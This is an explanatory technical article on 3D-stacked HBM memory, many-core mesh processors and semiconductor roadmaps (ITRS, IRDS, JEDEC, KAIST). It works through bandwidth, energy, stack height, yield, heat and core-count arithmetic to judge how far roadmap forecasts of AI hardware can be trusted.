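# Roadmaps for 3D-stacked chips and many-core meshes, and what they imply for the hardware available to AI

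## What stacked chips, on-chip meshes and technology roadmaps are

A 3D-stacked chip consists of two or more dies, the rectangular pieces of silicon that carry circuits, placed on top of one another and joined by vertical electrical connections. A many-core mesh is a single die on which a grid network connects tens to thousands of cores, each of which runs its own stream of instructions. A technology roadmap is a published table of technical values by year, such as the number of memory layers in a stack or cores on a die. The semiconductor industry has published them since 1992.

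Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data that must move between memory and processor. Estimating when a training run of a given size will become feasible therefore requires some view of future hardware, and roadmaps provide one with dates. How far those dates can be trusted depends on what the roadmap's authors meant by their numbers and how accurate similar numbers have been in the past.

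### Why processors wait for memory

A computer's main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which is dense and cheap but slow. Designers therefore put a smaller, faster memory, called the cache, on the processor die to hold the data a program is likely to need next. Processors have sped up far more than DRAM. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that peak hardware compute grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, or about 73% a year. DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, grew 100-fold, or about 26% a year, and bandwidth between chips grew only 30-fold.

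Engineers call this gap the memory wall. David Patterson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (2006), and the engineer James Hamilton posted their main points on his blog, Perspectives. A processor of the time could take 200 clock cycles to reach DRAM, while a multiplication might take only four. A cache only partly solves the problem. If a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, then according to *AI and Memory Wall*, DRAM alone determines the program's speed once those fetches take more than five cycles.

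Memory bandwidth limits a program less if the program does many operations on each byte it fetches. This ratio of operations to bytes is called arithmetic intensity, and the ratio needed to keep a processor busy keeps rising as compute grows faster than bandwidth. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak compute grew about seven-fold between Nvidia's A100 and its later B200, while memory bandwidth grew about four-fold. A program must do roughly 1.75 times as many operations per byte to keep the newer chip busy.

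In the mid-2000s, clock speeds were stalling because faster chips drew too much power. Engineers proposed using many simple cores in parallel to do more arithmetic, and moving memory much closer to the cores to supply them with data.

### Many simple cores on a mesh

Chip makers were already planning to double the number of cores with each generation. Patterson thought this was too timid, and said in the HPCwire interview *Confronting Parallelism* that they should aim for hundreds to thousands of simple cores.

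The case for small cores rests on Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows only with the square root of the amount of logic in it. In *Thousand Core Chips* (2007), a paper from Intel's research laboratory, Borkar calculated that doubling the logic in one core yields about 40% more performance, whereas replacing one large core with two smaller ones could yield 70 to 80% more. So a designer with a billion transistors for logic could build ten large cores, or a thousand small ones with far more total throughput, provided the software has enough work to divide among them.

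The cores then need a way to exchange data. In a mesh, each core has a router, a small switch with links to the neighboring routers in the grid. A core that needs something from elsewhere on the die sends a packet, which each router on the path holds briefly and passes on. Each wire is short, but a packet may have to cross many of them. Intel's 80-core research chip of 2007 had an 8-by-10 mesh, on which a packet travelling between opposite corners crosses 16 links. Splitting that grid into two halves of five columns each cuts only eight links. The data rate across such a cut is called the bisection bandwidth, and it limits how fast the two halves can exchange data.

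Chipmakers define a core differently. Hoskote, Vangal and colleagues, in *Teraflops Prototype Processor with 80 Cores*, counted each tile as a core, although the 80 tiles held 160 arithmetic engines. Graphics processors are counted in different units again, so a table that mixes these counts can show growth that comes only from the change in units.

Borkar saw the two remedies as parts of one design. A chip with thousands of cores would need hundreds of gigabytes per second from memory, and an ordinary memory bus, which runs across a circuit board, uses about 25 milliwatts for every gigabit per second. Moving 100 gigabytes per second would therefore take more than 20 watts. Over a few millimetres of wire, it would take only a watt or two, at 1 or 2 milliwatts per gigabit per second. Hoskote and colleagues likewise listed both the mesh and stacked memory among the technologies their chip was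 to prototype.

### An HBM stack from bottom to top

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory that reached the market. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, found that all the leading processors used for generative AI have it.

The base die, at the bottom of the stack, is a logic chip that connects the memory to the outside. The memory dies sit on top of it, usually 8 or 12 of them in the products that Patel and colleagues described, so an "8-high" stack contains nine dies. Power and data travel along through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal connections that pass through a die. To make them, manufacturers etch holes, fill them with metal and grind down the back of the wafer until the metal shows. Tiny solder balls called microbumps join each die to the next. The top memory die needs no TSVs because nothing sits above it, and manufacturers leave it thicker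 so that it survives handling. Hybrid bonding, an alternative to solder, presses the copper pads of two dies directly together. This removes the gap that the bumps take up and leaves room for more layers, but it is much harder to do reliably.

HBM's high bandwidth comes more from the number of data connections than from the speed of each one. The HBM4 standard, which the standards body JEDEC published in April 2025, has 2,048 connections running at up to 8 gigabits per second each, for a total of about 2 terabytes per second. A stack's capacity grows with the number of memory dies, and the largest stack the standard allows has 16 dies of 32 gigabits each, or 64 gigabytes.

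The TSVs take up silicon that could otherwise store data. Patel and colleagues compared two SK Hynix products and found that the HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while the ordinary DDR4 stores 0.296. A wafer of HBM therefore holds much less data than a wafer of ordinary memory, even before any losses in stacking.

### Beside the processor or on top of it

An HBM stack has to sit very close to the processor because more than a thousand wires run between them, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that densely. The usual solution is 2.5D packaging, so called because only the memory is a true 3D stack. The stacks and the processor lie side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring (Elahi, Badawy and Elshamy, 2025, *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells a version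 called CoWoS.

Space along the processor's edge is scarce in this arrangement because the memory stacks must touch the edge. Patel and colleagues note that the stacks can occupy only two of the processor's four sides, since the other two carry connections out of the package. Taller stacks add capacity without using more of the edge.

In 3D memory-on-logic stacking, the memory sits directly above or below the processor. The connections can spread over the whole face of the die, and they are shorter still. Borkar's design put a thinned memory die between the processor and the package. This kept the processor next to the heat sink, but its power and signals had to pass through the memory on TSVs. Black, Annavaram and colleagues, also at Intel, simulated a two-die version in *Die Stacking (3D) Microarchitecture* (2006), with one die 20 to 100 micrometres thick. They used the stacked memory as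 a large cache because the main memory their programs needed would not fit on one extra die.

Heat is the main concern with stacking. Two busy dies stacked together put out more heat per unit of area than one, and each added die is further from the heat sink. In 2.5D packaging, the processor and the memory each have their own path to the cooling, but the wires are longer and the processor's edge is crowded. HBM is a 3D stack of memory in a 2.5D package, so a roadmap entry for "3D integration" may mean either that or memory stacked on logic. The 2013 edition of the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap, which the Semiconductor Industry Association keeps online, proposed shortening wires by placing memory "immediately above" logic, an arrangement that HBM beside a processor does not provide.

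### Who publishes roadmaps

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) has the longest record. It grew out of a national roadmap that the American industry association began with a 1992 edition. The association's counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the first international edition followed in 1999. Working groups of experts from chip makers, their suppliers, government research bodies and universities wrote the chapters, which covered the next 15 years. The last ITRS edition is dated 2015. In May 2016 the engineering society IEEE took over the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), also with a 15-year horizon. The newest edition that the IRDS lists is a 2025 update.

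JEDEC's more than 360 member companies agree on how a memory must behave so that one firm's memory works with another firm's processor. An Nvidia director chaired the subcommittee for HBM, and the three large memory makers all took part. A standard like this is good evidence of what the firms are preparing to build, and Samsung reported that it had worked on HBM4 for three years before the standard was published. It is poor evidence of when products will arrive, because the announcement gave no year in which a 16-high stack would be on sale.

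Chip makers publish plans for their own products. Nvidia's roadmap, as Patel and colleagues described it in August 2025, increases memory per processor from 80 gigabytes on the A100 to 1,024 gigabytes on the future Rubin Ultra. A firm controls its designs and has customers who can hold it to its plans, but it also has reasons to sound ambitious.

University groups look furthest ahead. Teralab, Joungho Kim's laboratory at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), proposed a roadmap for HBM3 to HBM5 some years ago and followed it in 2025 with one for HBM4 to HBM8. The Korea Times' *AI memory chip guru to unveil roadmap for next-generation HBMs* (2025) reported that the laboratory meant the new roadmap as a "strategic direction". The 371-page document places HBM8 in 2038. Tom's Hardware warned in *HBM development roadmap revealed* that the roadmap described a hypothetical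 evolution, not any company's plan.

These publishers are not entirely separate. Kim also represented Korea in the ITRS, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Joungho's KAIST Lab, Driving the Future of HBM with Vibrant Energy*. When two roadmaps agree, the same people may have contributed to both, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

### Predictions, targets and needs

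A number in a roadmap can be a prediction, a target or a statement of need. A prediction is wrong if something else happens. A target is a value that somebody means to reach, so a miss may reflect the effort as much as the foresight. A statement of need gives a capability that the industry must have by a certain year to keep up some trend, and it can be correct even if the industry never achieves that capability.

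The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go, and stresses that no participating company had committed itself to the values. Colours in the tables showed how much confidence each value deserved. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to manufacture what was required. The committee intended red values only as warnings, and expected the industry to reach some of them late and never reach others.

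Yet the committee also conceded that the roadmap had become, to some extent, a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured themselves against it. It thought the targets were a reasonable guide for forecasters where a solution was known. It is therefore fair to check old roadmaps against products, but only for the white and yellow entries.

Readers can easily mistake a roadmap figure for a prediction. In the last edition of the ITRS, *System Integration* (2015) projected that a smartphone would draw 8.48 watts in 2029, although the same chapter gave 4 watts as the most a phone could draw. The projection extended a growth rate of about 5% a year to show the gap that low-power design would have to close, so a 2029 phone that drew less would not prove the roadmap wrong.

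KAIST TERALAB's numbers also mix observation with target-setting. The laboratory uses the name "Kim's law" for the observation that the number of layers in a 3D chip doubles about every two years, but also describes the law as a tool for setting research targets in the Korean industry. The IRDS describes itself as "a set of predictions" while listing identifying needs among its goals.

### Two ways to score a roadmap

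Slip is how many years after the roadmap's date a technology reached volume production. Error in size is the forecast value divided by the actual value in the forecast year.

In a hypothetical example, a roadmap projects a 64-gigabyte memory stack for 2020. The largest stack in volume production that year holds 16 gigabytes, and the 64-gigabyte stack arrives in 2024. The slip is four years, and the error in size is 64 ÷ 16 = 4. The slip is negative if the technology arrives early, and the error is below 1 if the largest stack in the target year is bigger than projected.

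The growth rate determines how large an error in size a given delay causes. In the example, capacity doubles every two years, so a four-year delay leaves it two doublings short, a factor of four. If capacity doubled every eight years, the same delay would leave it short by a factor of about 1.4. A modest delay can therefore cause a large error in an estimate of available hardware when the quantity is growing fast. For a technology that has never arrived, only the minimum delay is known, and it grows every year, but the error in size may still be measurable.

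How far a technology slips past its forecast date also depends on what counts as arrival. The ITRS dated a technology from when one company had it in production and a second followed, typically within three months. Production required customers to have approved the product for shipment, so a working prototype did not qualify. A large factory then needed another nine to twelve months to reach full output. Two people scoring the same forecast can therefore differ by a year if one counts from the first approved shipments and the other from full output.

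## What calculation shows about stacking memory

A reader can use simple arithmetic to calculate the bandwidth, power, height and yield of a memory stack before anyone has built it, and so check some roadmap entries well ahead of their dates. Heat is harder to estimate because it depends on what is under the stack and how the stack is cooled. For memory placed directly on a processor, most of the evidence comes from simulation.

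### Bandwidth

A stack's peak bandwidth is the number of its data connections multiplied by the rate of each. HBM4 has 2,048 connections running at 8 gigabits per second, which gives 16,384 gigabits, or 2,048 gigabytes, per second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives 51 gigabytes per second for an ordinary DDR5 memory module, one-fortieth of HBM4's bandwidth. The module's connections run at 6.4 gigabits per second, close to HBM4's 8, but it has only 64 of them.

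The first HBM, in 2013, had 1,024 connections, each running at 1 gigabit per second. Manufacturers kept the same number of connections for a decade and raised the rate to as much as 9.8 gigabits per second in HBM3E. HBM4 doubled the connections to 2,048 and set a slightly lower rate, which products already exceed. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), from the memory maker SK hynix and the Illinois Institute of Technology, lists 22 terabytes per second for Nvidia's Rubin processor, which has eight HBM4 stacks. That works out to nearly 11 gigabits per second for each connection.

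Adding layers to a memory stack does not raise its peak bandwidth. Yoon and colleagues note that a stack of four HBM4 dies already reaches the full rated bandwidth, and each further die adds only capacity. In the simulations in *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026), a 16-high stack delivered somewhat less bandwidth than shorter ones. A roadmap that projects taller stacks therefore projects more capacity, and it implies more bandwidth only if it also projects more connections or higher data rates.

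### Energy

A memory interface's power draw is its data rate times its energy per bit. One milliwatt per gigabit per second equals one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit. At Borkar's figure of 25 picojoules per bit for board connections, one HBM4 stack would need about 410 watts. At his figure of 1 to 2 picojoules per bit for short wires, it would need 16 to 33 watts. Rubin's eight faster stacks would together need 4,400 watts at the board figure, nearly twice Nvidia's 2,300-watt rating for the whole package.

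Borkar counted only the circuits that drive the wires. Reading from DRAM also takes energy to open a row of memory cells, carry the data across the die and send it down the TSVs. Total figures for HBM should therefore be higher than his short-wire rate, and they are:

- *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports measurements on real HBM2 chips and a power model that the researchers extended to HBM4. It gives 6.24 picojoules per bit at 4.8 gigabits per second and 6.73 at 8. No manufacturer had published current figures for HBM4, so the researchers scaled up those for HBM3E along trends they had measured on HBM2.
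- *RPU* (2026), a design study for an inference processor, uses a reported figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E.
- Ma and Patterson give 40 watts for an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second, which is about 3.1 picojoules per bit. They call their comparison a ballpark one.

| Basis | Energy per bit | Power at 2,048 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board bus, interface only (Borkar) | 25 pJ | 410 W |
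| HBM4, modelled (*Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*) | 6.7 pJ | 110 W |
| HBM3E, reported (*RPU*) | 3.4 pJ | 56 W |
| HBM4, ballpark (Ma and Patterson) | 3.1 pJ | 50 W |
| Wires of a few millimetres, interface only (Borkar) | 1–2 pJ | 16–33 W |

The HBM estimates differ by a factor of two. At full bandwidth, Rubin's memory would use roughly a quarter of the package's rated power by the lowest estimate and half by the highest.

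Borkar's numbers have held up well. *The Future of Memory* (2025) puts the signalling energy of HBM at about 2 picojoules per bit, the top of his short-wire range. The DDR5 module in Ma and Patterson's comparison draws 12 watts to deliver 51 gigabytes per second, or 29 picojoules per bit including the DRAM. Memory across a circuit board therefore still uses about ten times as much energy per bit as HBM.

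Taller stacks use more energy per bit. In the *RPU* model, opening a row takes 0.18 picojoules per bit when a program reads data in long runs. Moving a bit sideways takes 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, and moving it through a TSV takes 0.148 picojoules per layer. The vertical trip therefore takes about 2.4 picojoules across 16 layers, compared with 0.6 across four. A small stack with short paths in the same study used only 1.45 picojoules per bit in total, but it held just 768 megabytes and cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte as HBM3E.

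### Height

HBM4 stacks can be at most 775 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) tall. Jaesik Lee, who runs package engineering at SK hynix America, explained why in a talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Before a manufacturer attaches the metal plate that cools the package, it grinds the processor and the memory stacks back to bare silicon. The processor comes from a wafer 775 microns thick, so a taller memory stack would stick up above it and keep the plate from lying flat on both.

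Each layer must therefore be thinner when more are stacked. A die and the gap below it can together take up at most 65 microns in a 12-layer stack and 48 microns in a 16-layer stack. SK hynix thins the dies in its 16-high HBM4 to "around 50 microns" and makes the gaps between them half as large as in its 12-high product. The 50 must be rounded, because 16 dies of exactly that thickness would measure 800 microns even without the base die and the gaps.

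Such thin dies bend easily. SK hynix stacks all the dies, melts the solder between them in one heating, and fills the gaps with resin. Lee said the main difficulty in manufacturing a 16-high stack was filling gaps half the former size while keeping the dies from warping.

Gaps between dies also limit how much height thinning can save. In *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference*, Liu, Crawford and colleagues (2026) assumed 30-micron memory dies, 10-micron gaps and a 50-micron logic die at the bottom. Eighteen such memory layers would fit under 775 microns. Hybrid bonding, which manufacturers have repeatedly postponed, would remove the gaps and make room for 24. Both counts are slightly too high because the top die is usually thicker than the rest.

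The limit on stack height can change. It was 720 microns until HBM4, and the industry has discussed raising it to between 825 and 900 microns for 20-high stacks. At 900 microns, each layer in a 20-high stack would have 45 microns, almost as much as each layer in a 16-high stack has now. A forecast that derives the maximum number of layers from today's limit could therefore be too low, even if dies get no thinner.

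### Yield

Yield is the share of finished products that work. If every layer of a stack must work, and each has the same independent chance of working, the stack's yield is that chance raised to the power of the number of layers. Manufacturers don't usually publish their yields, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Layers | 99.5% per layer | 99% per layer | 98% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
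| 12 | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 20 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Lowering the yield per layer from 99% to 98% lowers the yield of a 16-high stack by about 13 percentage points. The good dies in a failed stack are also lost, so at 98% per layer a manufacturer uses about 22 memory dies for every working 16-high stack.

Testing dies before assembly keeps these losses from being much worse. Suppose 5% of memory dies are faulty when they leave the wafer. If a manufacturer stacked them untested, only 44% of 16-high stacks would have no faulty dies. If it tests them first and discards the bad ones, the loss per layer comes mainly from damage during thinning and bonding and from faults the test missed.

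Designers can improve yield by including spare rows of cells and spare connections, which can replace faulty ones after assembly. If spares could fix half of all layer failures in a process that yields 98% per layer, the effective yield per layer would rise to 99% and the yield of a 16-high stack would rise from 72% to 85%. The spares and the circuits for testing take up silicon. Working from photographs of HBM4 dies, Yoon and colleagues set aside 42 square millimetres of a 195-square-millimetre base die for self-test circuits and test connections, more than a fifth of its area.

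The simple formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when all the joints in a stack form in one heating. Poorly controlled heating may ruin many joints in one stack and none in another. If failures cluster this way, more stacks would survive than the table suggests for the same average failure rate per layer.

Prices are consistent with taller stacks being expensive to make, though the effect of yield can't be separated from that of demand using prices alone. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to the growing difficulty of making taller stacks and denser dies. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

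### Heat

Heat in a stack must travel up to the heat sink. It spreads easily within a die because silicon conducts heat well, but to reach the next die it has to cross insulating films and bonding material. Elahi and colleagues explain that the layers furthest from the heat sink, normally those next to the base die, therefore accumulate the most heat.

The material between stacked dies resists heat flow far more than the silicon does. In the thermal model of Liu and colleagues, each die conducts heat 50 times as well as the layer of resin and connections between dies. Thermal resistance is thickness divided by conductivity, so a 10-micron layer has about 17 times the resistance of a 30-micron die. If a processor under the stack gave off 0.7 watts per square millimetre and all the heat left through the top, each layer between dies would add 3.5°C to the processor's temperature. Eight layers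 would add 28°C and sixteen would add 56°C.

Hybrid bonding should lower this penalty. *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models hybrid-bonded memory on a processor and fits a simple formula for a tile of 100 square millimetres, in which each watt raises the temperature by 0.56°C plus 0.01°C per memory layer. A tile that gives off 100 watts would run 60°C above its surroundings with four layers and 68°C above with twelve. Each layer adds 1°C at that power density, while each gap in Liu and colleagues' model would add 5°C. The difference probably comes mostly from the kind of bond, so thermal forecasts for stacked chips depend heavily on when hybrid bonding arrives.

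DRAM tolerates less heat than logic. Each cell stores a bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the memory must refresh it periodically. The charge leaks faster at higher temperatures. According to *Beyond Host-Side Control*, HBM has an operating limit of 95°C and must refresh twice as often above 85°C, which leaves less time for reads.

Ordinary HBM beside a processor is already getting harder to cool. According to SK hynix figures that Tom's Hardware reported from Lee's talk, the thermal burden is 2.2 times higher across the generations he compared. Faster connections concentrate more power in the same area, and thinner dies mean that a larger share of the stack is oxide, which conducts heat poorly. The company has developed blocks that draw heat out of the stack, but Lee said it could not add them to any generation already in design. In *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP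 dishing*, Chiang (2026) describes heat as becoming the central bottleneck for the memory industry.

Putting HBM on top of a graphics processor (GPU) is much harder. In December 2025 the Belgian research centre imec presented a simulation of four HBM stacks, each of twelve hybrid-bonded dies, on a GPU with the cooling above them. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the simulated GPU reached 141.7°C while training an AI model, compared with 69.1°C in a similar system with the same cooling but the memory beside the GPU.

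Imec then changed the design step by step, merging memory stacks, improving how the silicon conducts heat, cooling the package from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed. Together these changes lowered the peak temperature to 70.8°C. Halving the clock speed lowered it from 120°C to below 100°C but made training steps 28% slower.

Imec still expects the stacked package to outperform the conventional one because stacking fits more computing into the same area, with up to four GPUs per package. Each GPU runs slower, so the advantage is in performance per area. Imec's James Myers described getting the memory below 100°C as a key target, but other researchers treat 95°C as the limit, so halving the clock might not be enough without the remaining measures.

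### The limit set by the processor's edge

*MemExplorer* (2026) calculates how much of a processor's edge can be used to connect memory in 2.5D packaging. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which caps the size of a processor die. If memory is placed along the two long sides, at most 66 millimetres of edge is available to it.

*Beyond Host-Side Control* puts the processor's interface to each HBM4 stack at 8 millimetres along the edge and 2.5 millimetres deep. Eight interfaces therefore fit along the 66 millimetres and together carry about 16 terabytes per second at the standard rate. In practice fewer stacks fit, because the stacks are wider than their interfaces. The blocks that Yoon and colleagues measured on HBM4 base dies are 10 millimetres wide, which would leave room for three stacks on each side. Nvidia's H100 has five stacks. The later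 B100 and Rubin have eight, but each joins two processor dies and so has more edge.

The edge limits the processor more with each generation. Better manufacturing fits more arithmetic units into the same area, but the edge stays the same length, so bandwidth can grow only if each millimetre of edge carries more data.

A narrower, faster link is one way to achieve that. *Beyond Host-Side Control* describes moving the wide memory interface from the processor to the base die of the stack and joining the two dies with a link that carries 10.5 terabits per second per millimetre, counting both directions, compared with 2.05 for the wide interface. The change would free 61% of the edge that HBM4 takes up and add about 7 square millimetres of circuitry to each base die. Each stack would then need only about 3 millimetres of edge, and the width of the stacks would become the tighter limit unless some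 could sit further away.

Memory stacked on the processor uses none of the processor's edge. Liu and colleagues set aside 18 square millimetres of their processor for TSVs to provide a memory bandwidth of 12 terabytes per second. Six HBM4 interfaces with about the same total bandwidth would take 120 square millimetres and 48 millimetres of edge.

### What simulations of memory on logic find

Most of the 2026 studies of 3D memory-on-logic chips concern inference, the use of a trained model. A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). Prefill does many operations on each byte it fetches, so arithmetic usually limits its speed. Decoding fetches the model's weights again for every token and does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth limits it. Ma and Patterson compare prefill to training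 because both process many tokens at once.

Ma and Patterson distinguish two ways to build such a chip. A designer can put processor circuits into the base die of ordinary HBM, which leaves each stack's bandwidth unchanged but lowers the power two- to threefold because data travels a shorter path. A custom design can instead have far more vertical connections, and therefore more bandwidth. They suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage to limit heat, since decoding needs little arithmetic. They also note that memory and logic from different firms may need a new industry standard to fit together.

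Yoon and colleagues designed a base-die chip with no central GPU. Sixteen 8-high HBM4 stacks form a four-by-four array, and each has a small processor in its base die that reads only that stack's memory. Because the stacks don't have to fit along a GPU's edge, the array has 44 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, twice Rubin's. Its estimated power rating is 1,052 watts, compared with Rubin's 2,300. In simulation it decoded up to 1.71 times as fast as one Rubin. The headline figure of 4.65 is its largest advantage over any design in the comparison.

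The array is much slower than Rubin at arithmetic, doing at most 352 trillion operations per second against Rubin's 4,000 trillion. The links between its stacks carry only 128 gigabytes per second in each direction. The array was slower than Rubin when a small model decoded short texts for many users at once. The researchers left prefill to Rubin, and for jobs with long prompts and short answers the array shortened the total time by at most 11.3%. A task limited by arithmetic, as training often is, would take at least 11 times as long on the array as on one Rubin. Most of the researchers work for SK hynix, which makes HBM, and the results come from their own simulator.

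Mo and colleagues studied the custom kind. They compared clusters of equal total silicon area, with every design scaled to an older 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Their standard 3D chip had four layers of memory, which provided 13.1 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 64 gibibytes of capacity. A scaled version of Nvidia's H200 had 4.8 terabytes per second and 141 gibibytes. The 3D designs decoded up to 2.79 times as fast when serving one request at a time, close to the 2.7-fold difference in bandwidth. With 1,024 requests at once, the chip reuses each weight many times, so bandwidth matters less, and the 3D designs were 1.30 to 1.48 times as fast. They did not speed up prefill.

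In the design of Mo and colleagues, usable bandwidth peaked at about nine memory layers and was 39.6% lower with twelve. Each connected layer adds bandwidth but takes area from the cores and their buffers. The processor needs enough buffer space to hold all the data on its way from memory, an amount equal to the bandwidth times the delay. At 13.1 terabytes per second and a delay of 100 nanoseconds, that is 1.3 megabytes. For prefill with many requests, the best chip had only two layers.

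All the designs that stayed cool enough in that study gave off less than about 0.8 watts per square millimetre. Mo and colleagues find this reassuring because Rubin already sustains at least 1.34 with liquid cooling. But Rubin has no memory on top of its processor, so the comparison could equally mean that a 3D chip must use about 40% less power per unit of area, and therefore do less arithmetic.

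Liu and colleagues found a further obstacle in the memory itself. DRAM is divided into banks, each of which can have only one row of cells open at a time, and switching rows takes time. In ordinary HBM, many banks share a connection, so one bank can send data while another switches. A 3D chip has so many connections that each may serve a single bank, which leaves the connection idle during the switch. With data spread evenly over the banks, decoding gained little from bandwidth above about 10 terabytes per second, and at 16 terabytes per second the delays took up 43% of the time. Software that placed data according to the order in which it would be used removed about 80% of that loss on average. Extra bandwidth again did not speed up prefill.

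Their simulated chip had eight layers of memory, 256 cores on a mesh and a limit of 0.7 watts per square millimetre. Since no commercial 3D AI chip existed, they checked the simulator against a Graphcore processor, using part of its on-chip memory to stand in for the stacked DRAM. The results agreed to within 6.8%. Mo and colleagues tested parts of their model on conventional Nvidia systems and on an emulation of their own 3D design. These checks support the speed estimates much better than the assumptions about heat and manufacturing.

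The advantage of stacking also depends on which chip it is compared with. Mo and colleagues compared their chips with the H100 and H200, which use older HBM. Rubin has 11 terabytes per second for each of its two processor dies, so 13.1 terabytes per second would be only about 1.2 times as much, if those dies are close to the study's 800 square millimetres. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) compares stacked designs with a conventional package, in which eight HBM4 stacks beside the processor deliver 14.9 terabytes per second after refresh. Heat halved the possible memory capacity when HBM4 was placed on top of the logic. Placing the logic on top solved the heat problem, but the DRAM itself could then supply only 13.2 terabytes per second, less than the conventional package.

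## What calculation shows about many-core meshes

The best number of cores for a chip depends on how evenly a program divides among them and how much data they must exchange. Engineers did most of these calculations between 2006 and 2010, and their answers ranged from a few tens of cores to a thousand or more. Much of the disagreement arose because they assumed different kinds of programs.

### The case for a thousand small cores

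Borkar began with Pollack's rule, under which a core with a hundredth of the logic runs a tenth as fast. He considered a chip with a billion transistors, which could hold ten large cores, 100 medium ones or 1,000 small ones. If a small core has a speed of 1, a medium one has a speed of about 3.2 and a large one has a speed of 10, so the total throughput is 100 with large cores, 316 with medium ones and 1,000 with small ones. A core's power use is proportional to its size, so all three designs draw about the same power.

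Borkar estimated that a future 300-square-millimetre die full of busy cores would draw almost 1,000 watts, which was still too much. He proposed letting each core run at either full or half speed. Power grows with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. A core at half speed needs only about 0.7 times the voltage, so it draws about a quarter of the power (0.5 × 0.7² ≈ 0.25). With every core at half speed, the die would draw about 200 watts. His overall estimate was 300 watts.

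He then compared three designs with equal power and equal cache: 12 large cores, 48 medium ones and 144 small ones. Each small core was a twelfth the size of a large one and, by Pollack's rule, about a third as fast, so the small cores together had roughly 3.5 times the throughput of the large ones. But the small cores performed poorly when they all worked on a single program, and did better as the chip ran more programs at once.

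### Amdahl's law

The single program ran badly because of Amdahl's law. Part of a program is usually serial, meaning that its steps must run one after another on a single core, and extra cores do nothing to shorten that part. If s is the serial share of the running time on one core and N is the number of cores, then:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

In Borkar's example, 6.7% of the program is serial, so sixteen cores run it only eight times as fast as one core. A thousand cores run it about 15 times as fast, and adding more would make almost no difference.

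Small cores are at a double disadvantage because the serial part also runs on a slow core. On the billion-transistor chip, ten large cores would run this program about 62 times as fast as one small core, while the thousand small cores would run it only 15 times as fast. The two designs are equally fast when about 1% of the program is serial, and the small cores are faster when the serial share is lower.

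In *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2007), Hill and Marty looked for the best mix of core sizes under both rules. For a program that is 99% parallel and a chip with room for 1,024 small cores, using only small cores gave a speedup of 91. Using about 100 cores, each ten times as large, gave 161. Using one big core for the serial part and filling the remaining space with small cores gave 531. In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2017), they suggested that this last design had best anticipated chips that combine a few ordinary cores with a many-core graphics processor.

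Amdahl's law also assumes that the problem stays the same size. Juurlink and Meenderinck objected that people usually use more cores to solve bigger problems, in a 2012 paper, *Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful*, whose abstract Wadler (2013) posted on his blog. Gustafson's law instead assumes that the running time stays constant and the parallel work grows with the number of cores. If the serial part takes 6.7% of the time on a thousand cores, they do 933 times as much work as one core would in the same time. AI training fits this assumption fairly well, since developers use larger machines to train larger models.

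### Distance and bandwidth on a grid

Neither law counts the time that cores spend exchanging data. On a mesh with k rows and k columns, the longest route runs between opposite corners and crosses 2(k − 1) links. *Interconnection Networks* (Enright Jerger, 2014) gives the average route as about 2k/3 links if every core is equally likely to send to every other. A cut down the middle crosses k links, one for each row.

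*Topology* (Krishna, 2020) calculates how much traffic that cut allows. Half of the k² cores lie on each side, and with random destinations half of their packets go to the other side. When each core sends one packet, k²/4 packets must cross the k links in each direction, or k/4 per link. If a link carries one packet per clock cycle, each core can send at most 4/k packets per cycle.

| | 64 cores (8 × 8) | 1,024 cores (32 × 32) | 262,144 cores (512 × 512) |
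|---|---|---|---|
| Longest route, in links | 14 | 62 | 1,022 |
| Average route, in links | 5.3 | 21.3 | 341 |
| Links across the middle | 8 | 32 | 512 |
| Links across the middle per core | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/512 |
| Packets per core per cycle, random traffic | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/128 |

Going from 64 to 1,024 cores multiplies the number of cores by 16 but the bisection bandwidth only by four, so each core's share falls to a quarter of what it was. Delays also grow. With ideal routers and wires that each take one cycle, a packet needs about 14 cycles on the 64-core mesh, and Krishna's formula gives about 46 for 1,024 cores.

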